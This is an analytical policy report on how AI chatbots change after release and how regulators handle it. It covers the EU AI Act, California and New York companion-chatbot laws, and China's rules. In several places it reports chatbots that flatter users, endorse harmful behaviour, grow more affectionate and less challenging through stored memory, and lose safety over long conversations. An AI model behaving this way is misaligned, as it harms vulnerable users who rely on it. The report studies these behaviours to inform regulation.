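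One participant is Limbic, whose voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that sessions are scheduled and last 20 minutes. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over. The pilot thus sets the patient group and supervision, while Limbic's design sets the session length. FDA has not yet established how safe or effective the service is, and the pilot is meant to help determine this.

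### A safe dose of conversation

Every clozapine tablet of a given strength contains the same amount of the drug, but equal amounts of conversation with an AI system can have very different effects. A company can measure exactly how many minutes or messages a person uses, but that doesn't distinguish a hundred messages about a spreadsheet from a hundred about a belief that the user is being watched.

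Moore and colleagues replayed conversations with suicidal users and found that longer histories can still increase risk for some people. This supports limits for vulnerable users but does not establish a safe daily number of messages, because the researchers tested models' replies, not how different amounts of use affect people.

There is also no equivalent of a blood test for a user's state of mind. At the FDA's November meeting, Rebecca Haigler of the consultancy Healthsperien noted that mental health lacks clear biomarkers. Software can scan messages for signs of distress, and companies can give users questionnaires, but people may hide how they feel or not recognise that they are unwell.

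A doctor can also refuse to prescribe a medicine such as clozapine, and a pharmacist can refuse to dispense it, whereas someone who reaches a limit on one chatbot can usually open another. Prescriptions could work for a therapy device such as the one FDA's committee discussed, but they would be disproportionate for a general-purpose assistant that most people use for ordinary tasks.

### Conditions a company can measure

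These difficulties do not rule out an operating envelope for chatbots. Some of the most important conditions are much easier to measure than a user's state of mind, and a company can enforce limits on several of them in software.

| Condition | How a company can measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Count turns, tokens or minutes | A user can continue the same conversation in a new session |
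| Persistent memory | Check whether it is on, and count the entries and their age | The content matters as well as the amount |
| Tools | List the tools and the actions each one allows | A web browser or code tool allows a very wide range of actions |
| Age group | Verify or estimate the user's age | Estimates can be wrong, and verification requires personal data |
| Topic | Classify the messages | The topic can change suddenly, and classifiers make mistakes |
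| State of mind | Infer it from messages or questionnaires | There is no dependable direct measure |

No company can specify in advance everything a user will write, so the envelope would limit some causes of drift and leave others open.

Even when a company can measure a condition, it needs evidence to decide where to set the limit. A cap of 50 turns would prevent a 200-turn session, but in Salmani and Lewis's experiment with repeated harmful requests, most of the decline in safety had occurred by the sixth reply. A much lower cap would interrupt many harmless conversations. With either cap, a user could carry much of the earlier context into the next session if memory stayed on.

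A company can make the remaining conditions easier to manage by narrowing the product. Innolitics describes a device from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. The device combines a conversational interface with a fixed protocol and works under a clinician's supervision. Because the protocol stays the same whatever the patient says, the manufacturer has something definite to test. A general-purpose chatbot could use the same approach for a particular function, such as advice on medicines, but using it for every conversation would make the chatbot much less useful.

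## When does AI law treat a changed system as a new one?

The EU's AI Act uses an idea similar to the FDA's change plans. Before a company releases an AI system for a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, it must assess the system and can list the changes it expects later. An unplanned change may legally make the system a new one, which needs another assessment.

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The company that sells the homework helper would be its provider, and a school that uses it would be a deployer.

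The rules on change apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. A homework helper that only explains chemistry would probably not be high-risk, but one that scored exams would be.

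None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the date for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies a reason to avoid making such changes to older systems.

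### What counts as a substantial modification

The Act's definition of an AI system allows for change. Under Article 3(1), a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so software can qualify whether or not it adapts. Article 3(23) then defines a substantial modification, which has three elements:

1. The system changes after the provider has put it on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the check before release that a system meets the Act's requirements.
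3. The change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Almost any change in behaviour could affect one of them, and the Act does not specify how large the effect must be. In a worked example, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes an update that reduced a language model's rate of recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Even this large drop would not settle the legal question, because Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold.

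The Act's preamble seems to set a lower bar than Article 3(23) for treating a changed system as new. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system becomes new whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but the articles take precedence.

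The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which were still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, deal only with which systems are high-risk.

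CERRE suggests that the new guidelines sort changes into four layers:

- changes to the model, such as fine-tuning on new data;
- changes to the system around it, such as new tools, new data sources or a system prompt that unlocks new abilities;
- changes to safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds;
- changes to the organisation, such as who oversees the system.

This list would cover most of the deployment conditions that a company sets. It is less suited to conditions that build up in use, such as a long conversation, because nobody decides to make those changes.

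### Planned learning and feedback loops

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*). It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation.

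A bank could use this exemption for a credit-scoring model that it retrains every month. The bank might specify the kind of data it will use, the minimum accuracy and the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women. A retrained model would legally remain the same system if it stayed within these limits, but could count as a new one if it didn't, even with higher overall accuracy.

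Outside scrutiny is usually weaker than for FDA's change plans because providers of most Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessment. They both write the limits and judge whether those limits are adequate, although national authorities can investigate later.

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a hiring tool rarely shortlists older applicants, few of them will be hired, and a model retrained on successful employees may learn to rate older applicants even lower. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update created a comparable risk, but Article 15 did not apply to ChatGPT as a general chatbot.

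*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a way to fit a self-changing credit agent into the exemption. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent can alter only the software around it, by choosing from a fixed set of edits that the provider can give an examiner in full in advance. This makes the possible changes much easier to assess. However, the paper's benchmark contains no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so its experiments cannot show whether the edits would introduce bias. The view that this design fits the exemption is also the paper's own interpretation of the law.

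A fixed set of edits is feasible for an agent with one narrow task. For most systems, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) calls it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative systems with a vague purpose. The paper suggests combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few overall levels, and considering a new assessment when a system drops from one level to another. This would prevent small fluctuations from triggering repeated assessments. However, good results on other measures could hide a serious decline in safety in a combined score, so a provider would also need a minimum score for safety alone.

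Small planned updates can add up too. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that the EU's AI Office could require periodic checks on whether a series of them amounts to one. Such checks would catch the slow decline that could occur with releases as frequent as Cursor's. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the CERRE report. They have an interest in lenient treatment of routine updates, though periodic checks would add to their work.

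### A hiring tool with a new cut-off

In one of CERRE's cases, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, this is likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

In a more difficult version, the retailer's human resources department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor supplied. Suppose 500 younger and 500 older people apply. With a cut-off of 80 points, the tool shortlists 100 younger applicants (20%) and 90 older ones (18%). With a cut-off of 70, it shortlists 200 (40%) and 150 (30%). The gap has grown from two percentage points to ten, although the code, the model and its training data are the same.

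CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The tool has changed since release but its purpose has not, so the answer depends on the other parts of Article 3(23). A ten-point gap could affect compliance with the requirements on bias and accuracy. If the vendor had assessed cut-offs from 60 to 90, the change would be planned and the retailer could make it freely. If the vendor had tested only 80, the retailer would have a much weaker case. A vendor that supplies an adjustable setting expects customers to use it, but may not have assessed every value.

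The consequences for the retailer could be considerable. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a deployer or another company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

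The retailer could therefore take on a provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment, by moving a slider. The original vendor would stop being the provider of that system but would have to help the retailer. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, although this would be little use if the system is already high-risk.

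The vendor can test a wide range of settings in its first assessment, which costs more before release but lets customers adjust the tool without worry, or it can test one setting and leave customers with the legal risk. The simplest protection for the retailer would be software that blocks any cut-off outside the tested range, because the HR staff who use the settings are unlikely to have read the conformity assessment.

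### A hospital update that affects another system

CERRE's other main case involves four high-risk systems from different vendors in one hospital. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set how readily an alarm sounds after the operation. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

The vendor of System A retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were designed around A's old scores, so the update can make C less safe even though nobody has changed C. Suppose A's estimate of an 80-year-old patient's risk of complications falls from 12% to 8%. If C sets sensitive alarm limits only for patients above 10%, it will now monitor this patient less closely and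 may miss a deterioration it would have caught before.

The definition of a substantial modification fits this case poorly because it applies to one system at a time. A's change was planned, and C has not changed in any ordinary sense. CERRE finds no clear answer in the Act on who is responsible for the combination.

Post-market monitoring offers some protection. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse evidence about a high-risk system throughout its life and, where relevant, to examine how it interacts with other AI systems. The vendor of C should therefore eventually notice that its alarms are missing patients, but this could take a long time if serious complications are rare. A warning from A's vendor before the update would be much quicker, but CERRE notes that the Act contains few rules on how companies in such a chain should notify one another. The hospital may be the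 only party that knows how all four systems connect, so it would be sensible for its contracts to require advance notice and a joint test.

### Does memory count as a change?

The retailer changed a setting and A's vendor released an update, so both cases at least began with a decision. Persistent memory can alter a system without one. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguish memory from two simpler kinds of adaptation:

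- **Adaptation within known limits.** An agent picks from a documented list of tools, learns from the text of the current session or looks up stored documents. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Changes to the weights.** An agent's model learns from its users after release. This may be a substantial modification if the provider did not assess it in advance.
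- **Emergent drift.** An agent builds up memory across sessions that gradually changes how it works, or finds uses for its tools that the provider did not anticipate. Nannini and colleagues consider this the hardest case.

Osmond and Jego object to describing memory as learning. They warn that the word "learning" could lead regulators to demand re-certification, impact assessments or new registration for a system that "has not changed at all", since its weights stay frozen. They would prefer regulators to examine what a developer chooses to store, what the software retrieves and what instructions the system prompt contains for using it. They criticise guidance from New South Wales and New Zealand and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, but do not apply their criticism to Article 3(23).

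They are right about the weights, but a system's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Bensal and colleagues found such changes in responses to users' moral misconceptions, and Shao and colleagues found them in refusals of harmful requests. A certificate based on tests without stored memories could therefore be misleading about how the system behaves in use.

The AI Act also regulates systems, and a memory store is part of the system. Its definition of substantial modification, in Article 3(23), mentions neither weights nor learning. If a provider planned for memory to grow and tested the results, the growth is not a substantial modification. If memory pushes the system's behaviour outside the assessed limits, arguing that the weights are frozen would be a poor defence. The risk of needless re-certification therefore seems fairly low under EU law, at least for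 a provider that tests its memory feature properly.

The word "learning" matters for two other provisions, because Article 43(4)'s exemption and Article 15's duty to prevent feedback loops both apply to systems that "continue to learn". A company that denied its memory feature was learning might escape the duty. It would lose the explicit exemption, but could still argue under Article 3(23) that it had foreseen the change.

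It is harder to say when the change happened. The EU's product rules traditionally deal with separate events, such as a new part or a software update. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to those rules treats a changed product as new if three conditions are met: an unanticipated change alters its functions, type or performance; the risk increases or changes in nature; and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a system changes by accumulating memory, there is no single moment of change and no new act of supply. Article 43(4) partly solves this by requiring reassessment even when the same deployer keeps using the system, but a provider still has to work out when the behaviour changed enough to require it.

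Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers regularly save a snapshot of an agent's memory, tools and rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it if the difference exceeds a set threshold. The snapshots would also let an auditor reproduce a failure. But a companion app with millions of users has a different memory for each one, so its provider could realistically test only a sample.

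Undoing a change may also be difficult. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested an agent whose description of itself had been edited and later restored. The agent accumulated 50 memories while the edit was in place. After the restoration, its behaviour was still almost as far from the original as it had been during the edit. The memories may have preserved the change, but according to the paper, the way behaviour was measured could also explain the result. If memories do have this effect, a company that restores an approved system prompt may still be running a system that behaves differently from the one approved.

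Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if they cannot trace how the agents' behaviour drifts. They wrote this in April 2026, before the high-risk duties were postponed, so the conclusion will have practical force only when those duties apply. The conclusion follows mainly from the requirements on oversight, robustness and monitoring, and would hold even if drift never counted as a substantial modification.

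Drift within one long conversation is also hard to call a change to the system. A system that drifts by turn 200 would have done the same on the day of its release if someone had talked to it for long enough. The fault would lie in an assessment that stopped at turn 10. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, so its provider would still have to correct the problem.

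### Updates to general-purpose and frontier models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The AI Act has separate rules for them, which have applied since August 2025. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For each one, the provider gives the AI Office a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The Code gives several examples:

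- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power during use.
- The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, changes materially.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs with this model or a similar one.
- New evidence undermines the earlier tests.
- A condition occurs that the provider had itself named as one that would invalidate its justification.

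If the provider makes a deliberate change that requires updating the report, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

These triggers are broader than the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. Giving a model persistent memory, or putting it in an agent that works alone for days, could require an updated report even if the weights stayed the same. Research showing that short tests had missed a danger in long conversations could also require one. But the change has to matter for a systemic risk. The Code concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale harmful manipulation, so a companion app that gradually encourages one user's delusions would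 probably not qualify.

App companies are even less likely to come under these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Writing a system prompt, adding memory or removing a session limit involves no training, so it falls below that threshold.

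California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

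SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The law does not define a substantial modification, so developers can adapt the threshold to their own models, but two companies could treat the same change differently. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* proposes a standard record for updates, with a summary of how behaviour changed and the material needed to reproduce the result. If developers used such records, outsiders could at least compare their decisions.

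### A chatbot that drifts without being changed

Suppose the companion app uses a model whose developer tested and reported it properly. Over several months, the app stores hundreds of notes about a lonely user, and its replies become steadily more affectionate and less likely to challenge the user's beliefs. Neither company has altered the model, the system prompt or the memory feature. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply.

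| Rules | What they cover | What requires a new assessment or report | Result for the companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | High-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Not covered, because companionship is not a listed high-risk use |
| Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, if the provider has signed | Loss of the justification for accepting systemic risks | No update, unless the problem reveals a systemic risk |
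| SB 53 | Frontier models | Deployment of a new or substantially modified version | No new report, because nobody has deployed a new version |

A general-purpose system also lacks a baseline. CERRE observes that the test for a substantial modification compares a system with its initial conformity assessment, and a general chatbot has never had one. A regulator who wanted to show that the app had drifted too far would have no official record of how it should have behaved.

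Calling a product general-purpose does not always keep it off the high-risk list. According to the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft treats a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A chatbot advertised for screening job applicants could therefore be high-risk. A companion app normally would not be, although inferring emotions from a user's voice could make it so.

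Other rules still apply to the app. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, whether or not a system is high-risk. Some chatbot statutes regulate conditions of use directly, and the EU Product Liability Directive may help an injured user get compensation.

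## Which conditions of use do chatbot laws already fix?

The AI Act's rules on modified systems would probably not cover the companion app, but newer laws regulate such products directly. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve US states with companion chatbot laws at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter laws for children, and China has had national rules since 15 July 2026.

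Much chatbot legislation concerns what a chatbot may say. Some of it also limits deployment conditions, mainly session length, memory and persona.

### Session length

California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to give reminders to users the company knows are minors. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, the chatbot must suggest a break and say that it is not human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

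China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. These services must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), this is a separate requirement that applies to adults and children, whether or not they show signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead presents it as a duty towards users who show such signs. The services must also let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation when they try to.

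California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, goes further by limiting children's time with chatbots. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

| Law | Who it covers | Rule on time | In force |
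|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Users in California known to be under 18 | Reminder at least every three hours | Now, but SB 1119 repeals it |
| China's Interim Measures | Users of any age | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Since 15 July 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Users in California under 18 | One hour per continuous session and two hours per day, by default | From 1 July 2027 |

SB 1119's limits stay in place unless a parent changes them through an account linked to the child's. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) does not define a session or state how long a child must wait before starting another. The two-hour limit covers all the companion chatbots that one company controls, so a child who reaches it can still switch to a competitor's.

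The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave California law requiring neither break reminders nor time limits for children from January to June 2027. The section of SB 1119 that deletes the three-hour reminder has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The new limits start six months later.

### Memory

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. One prohibition limits memory by barring a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it obtained more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026).

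Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at 4 p.m. that her parents are divorcing. The rule lets the chatbot refer to this at 6 p.m. in the same session, but not in a new session opened ten minutes after she closes the first. It therefore restricts persistent memory but has little effect on the history of a single long conversation. This priority is sensible if stored profiles increase agreement more than full chat histories do, as Jain and colleagues found for three models. The rule protects less against the effects of conversation length that Moore and colleagues found in *DelusionEval*.

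SB 1119 instead requires companies to turn persistent memory off by default for children, but lets parents turn it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may leave memory on by default if it has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its child safety measures. These guardrails could stop memory from reviving risky topics or limit long conversations. California explicitly treats memory as a condition that can weaken a system's other safeguards.

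A company may also store a 16-year-old's old conversations for the teenager to continue later, if it does not use them to build a lasting profile. This makes the time limits less effective against drift, because the model would still receive the old text when a conversation resumed. At one exchange (two messages) a minute, two hours a day would produce 240 messages. A teenager who resumed the same conversation the next day could pass 350 messages, the length of history with which Moore and colleagues found worse responses to suicidal users.

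The Business Council, a New York employers' group, calls the twelve-hour rule arbitrary and argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that it would interfere with customer service, account preferences and accessibility features. The first two concerns are fairly weak, because the final law exempts chatbots that handle only customer service, and a preference for short answers is not obviously a personal matter. The accessibility concern is stronger. A pupil's dyslexia could count as health information, so a chatbot that remembered to use simpler layouts for that pupil might break the law.

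A chatbot's forgetting can also be dangerous. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot should probably be more careful with an ambiguous message on Tuesday. California's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed for a child's safety and user preferences, including educational settings. New York's memory rule has no such exceptions. The state's attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and exceptions to the memory rule would be a good subject for one.

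### Personas and flattery

The other features New York prohibits mostly concern what a chatbot says. It may not suggest to a minor that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions. It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or present itself as an authority figure. It may not offer personal opinions, even when asked, and it may not flatter the user.

California's list for children is similar but less absolute. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent each behaviour, and it restricts only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context. A chatbot tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job" would almost certainly comply in California, but in New York the remark could count as a personal opinion and perhaps also as flattery.

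Even the homework helper's persona could be a problem in New York, because a "patient tutor" has something like a professional relationship with a pupil, and a teacher is an authority figure. The law also mentions fictional characters, so a literature exercise in which pupils interview Hamlet might be unlawful if the chatbot stayed in character.

New York's definition covers a feature that produces the prohibited behaviour "at any point during" an interaction. This matters because a model's tone can drift during a conversation, as Reani and colleagues found. A company could forbid emotional language in the system prompt and find no problems in a ten-turn test, but still break the law if the chatbot professed affection at turn 200.

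The phrase also makes rare failures important, because a small risk per turn adds up over a long conversation. If a chatbot claimed once to have feelings, the company might argue that one reply is not a "design feature". The law does not settle how often a behaviour must occur to count as one, but the company could not easily argue that a short test had been enough.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, any profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law does not define whether a violation is counted per reply, per user or per feature, which could greatly change the total. Users cannot sue under the law.

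### Crisis response

All twelve state laws in the survey require a company to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer them to a crisis service. Tobey and colleagues note that most of these laws make a crisis protocol a condition of offering the chatbot. Some laws extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders.

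New York's earlier companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, belongs to this group. It requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help and remind them that they are talking to a computer. It has no separate, stricter duties for minors. S9051B leaves it in place.

A referral at the first mention of suicide may not be enough, because safeguards can weaken later in the conversation, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require protocols to include further steps for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law, the most specific, requires the chatbot to provide "additional intervention" if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. The company must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what this intervention will be.

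Oregon's rule suits long conversations better than a single referral does, but it depends on the system still detecting the danger at turn 200. A company could comply more reliably by running a separate classifier on each message, because the classifier would not need to process the whole conversation. However, the classifier might miss a risk that was clear only from earlier messages.

SB 1119 adds a stronger duty when a company determines there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. An earlier draft covered a wider range of risks and required notification within 12 hours by default.

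Chinese services must intervene when any user is clearly in a life-threatening situation and notify a guardian or emergency contact, so they have to collect contact details when people register. This could bring help sooner than a hotline number that the user ignores. But it also reduces adults' privacy, and some people may avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts if they know the service could call a relative.

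### Updates and audits

SB 1119 also requires a company to assess the risks to children, and take reasonable measures against those risks, before it releases a new or substantially modified version of a chatbot in California. A substantial modification is any new version, release or other update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. This definition is broader than the AI Act's because it includes planned changes and does not depend on whether the system is high-risk. Adding a memory feature would probably count, but a gradual change in how the chatbot behaves with one user probably would not, because the company has released no update.

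Independent auditors will check whether companies comply. A company must have its first audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first makes a chatbot public, whichever is later, and then another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification that its own assessment found would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

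The audits could produce useful evidence on safeguards, because auditors must describe how the company tested them. However, the public will see only a high-level summary. The full report stays with the company unless the attorney general has cause to request it, and even then it remains confidential. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of the rules on crisis response, default settings and prohibited behaviour.

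China requires a new safety assessment when a company adds relevant features, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, so regulators will receive some information about session length.

### Evidence on reminders, limits and protocols

There is reasonable evidence that the behaviour these laws target can be harmful. The California committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Even one conversation with a sycophantic system made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. These findings support rules against flattery but do not show that a legal ban will reduce it.

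The evidence on reminders is weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes two sources that doubt reminders work. Fraser and colleagues write that many users already know a companion is not a person but still respond to it emotionally. Minnesota's attorney general argues that a chatbot's humanlike design can mislead people despite reminders that it is not real. If they are right, telling users that a chatbot is artificial will often not change how they feel. But neither passage describes an experiment comparing people who did and did not receive reminders, and neither discusses suggestions to take a break.

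A company could test this by randomly assigning users to get a reminder after one hour, after three hours or not at all. It could then compare how long they continued, whether they came back sooner and how they felt several weeks later. A reminder might lead people to stop, but it might also irritate them or become so familiar that they ignore it.

The evidence for SB 1119's one-hour limit is mostly indirect. Longer histories made some models respond less safely to vulnerable users, so shorter sessions should help if each one starts with a fresh context. But when a user keeps pressing a harmful request, safety can decline within a few replies, long before the hour is up. Even if it doesn't prevent drift, a time limit could be worthwhile because it leaves more time for sleep, school and other people.

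For crisis protocols, the important outcome is whether people in danger receive help. OpenAI reported improvements in internal tests, but those tests measured the quality of replies, not whether users called a hotline or were safer afterwards. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. The data may show how often protocols are needed, but without a comparison group they will not show how many suicides the protocols prevent.

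The effects of China's rules are already easier to see. As the rules' start date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-built personas from Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps. Tencent had done the same with Yuanbao two weeks earlier. Some people had modelled these personas on dead relatives or partners, and they had only about ten days' notice. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* describes grief and anger among users and relief among some parents.

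The shutdown may also have moved the problem to other apps. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, and smaller apps kept their personas, so it is unclear whether emotional dependence rose or fell overall. The shutdown shows that companies may respond to a vague rule by removing a feature entirely, even if the rule would have allowed a safer version.

### Definitions that cover general assistants

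New York's S9051B applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The Business Council objects that this definition could cover tutoring tools, reading aids, coding assistants and shopping assistants, none of which were built as companions. New York's earlier law was much narrower. It covered systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue.

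The final law addresses part of this criticism. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and those used only for research, technical help or efficiency, if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. Lawmakers had removed a right for individuals to sue and a ban on words such as "I" and "me", which the Business Council also opposed.

A general-purpose assistant cannot use the exemptions for narrow tools, because its main purpose is answering questions on any topic. There is good reason for the laws to cover it. As the California committee points out, ChatGPT and Gemini can act as companions even though their makers sell them for many other uses. A law limited to products marketed as companions would not protect a student who starts with homework questions and ends up confiding in the same chatbot every night.

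Wide coverage makes more sense for some rules than for others. A homework assistant should never encourage a child to self-harm, but a child may well benefit from its opinion on an essay. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Jim Steyer of the child safety group Common Sense Media calls the law the country's strongest on children and AI, which could be true even if Gluck is right.

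China distinguishes companions from tools by whether a service provides continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide it. This test leaves out most of the Business Council's examples, but it leaves companies to judge when an ordinary assistant has become a companion.

### Age checks, privacy and speech

A company can apply special rules to children only if it knows which users are children. New York therefore requires companies to check users' ages before offering adults any feature that is prohibited for children. The Business Council objects that this forces adults to hand over sensitive data and raises constitutional problems.

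The law limits the privacy risk. Companies must offer more than one method, including at least one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may not use the information for anything else and must delete it immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These protections are useful, but anonymous methods may be less accurate, and a company that handles data even briefly can still lose it.

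California lets a company either obtain the user's age group from the operating system or app store, or avoid checking ages by applying the children's protections to everyone. Avoiding age checks protects privacy better, but it would subject adults to the one-hour limit and turn off the chatbot's memory for them unless the company learned that they were not children. Most companies with adult customers will probably prefer age checks.

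Age checks can also fail. China's national identity system should make children easier to identify, but Just Security reports that some register with an adult's identity or phone number.

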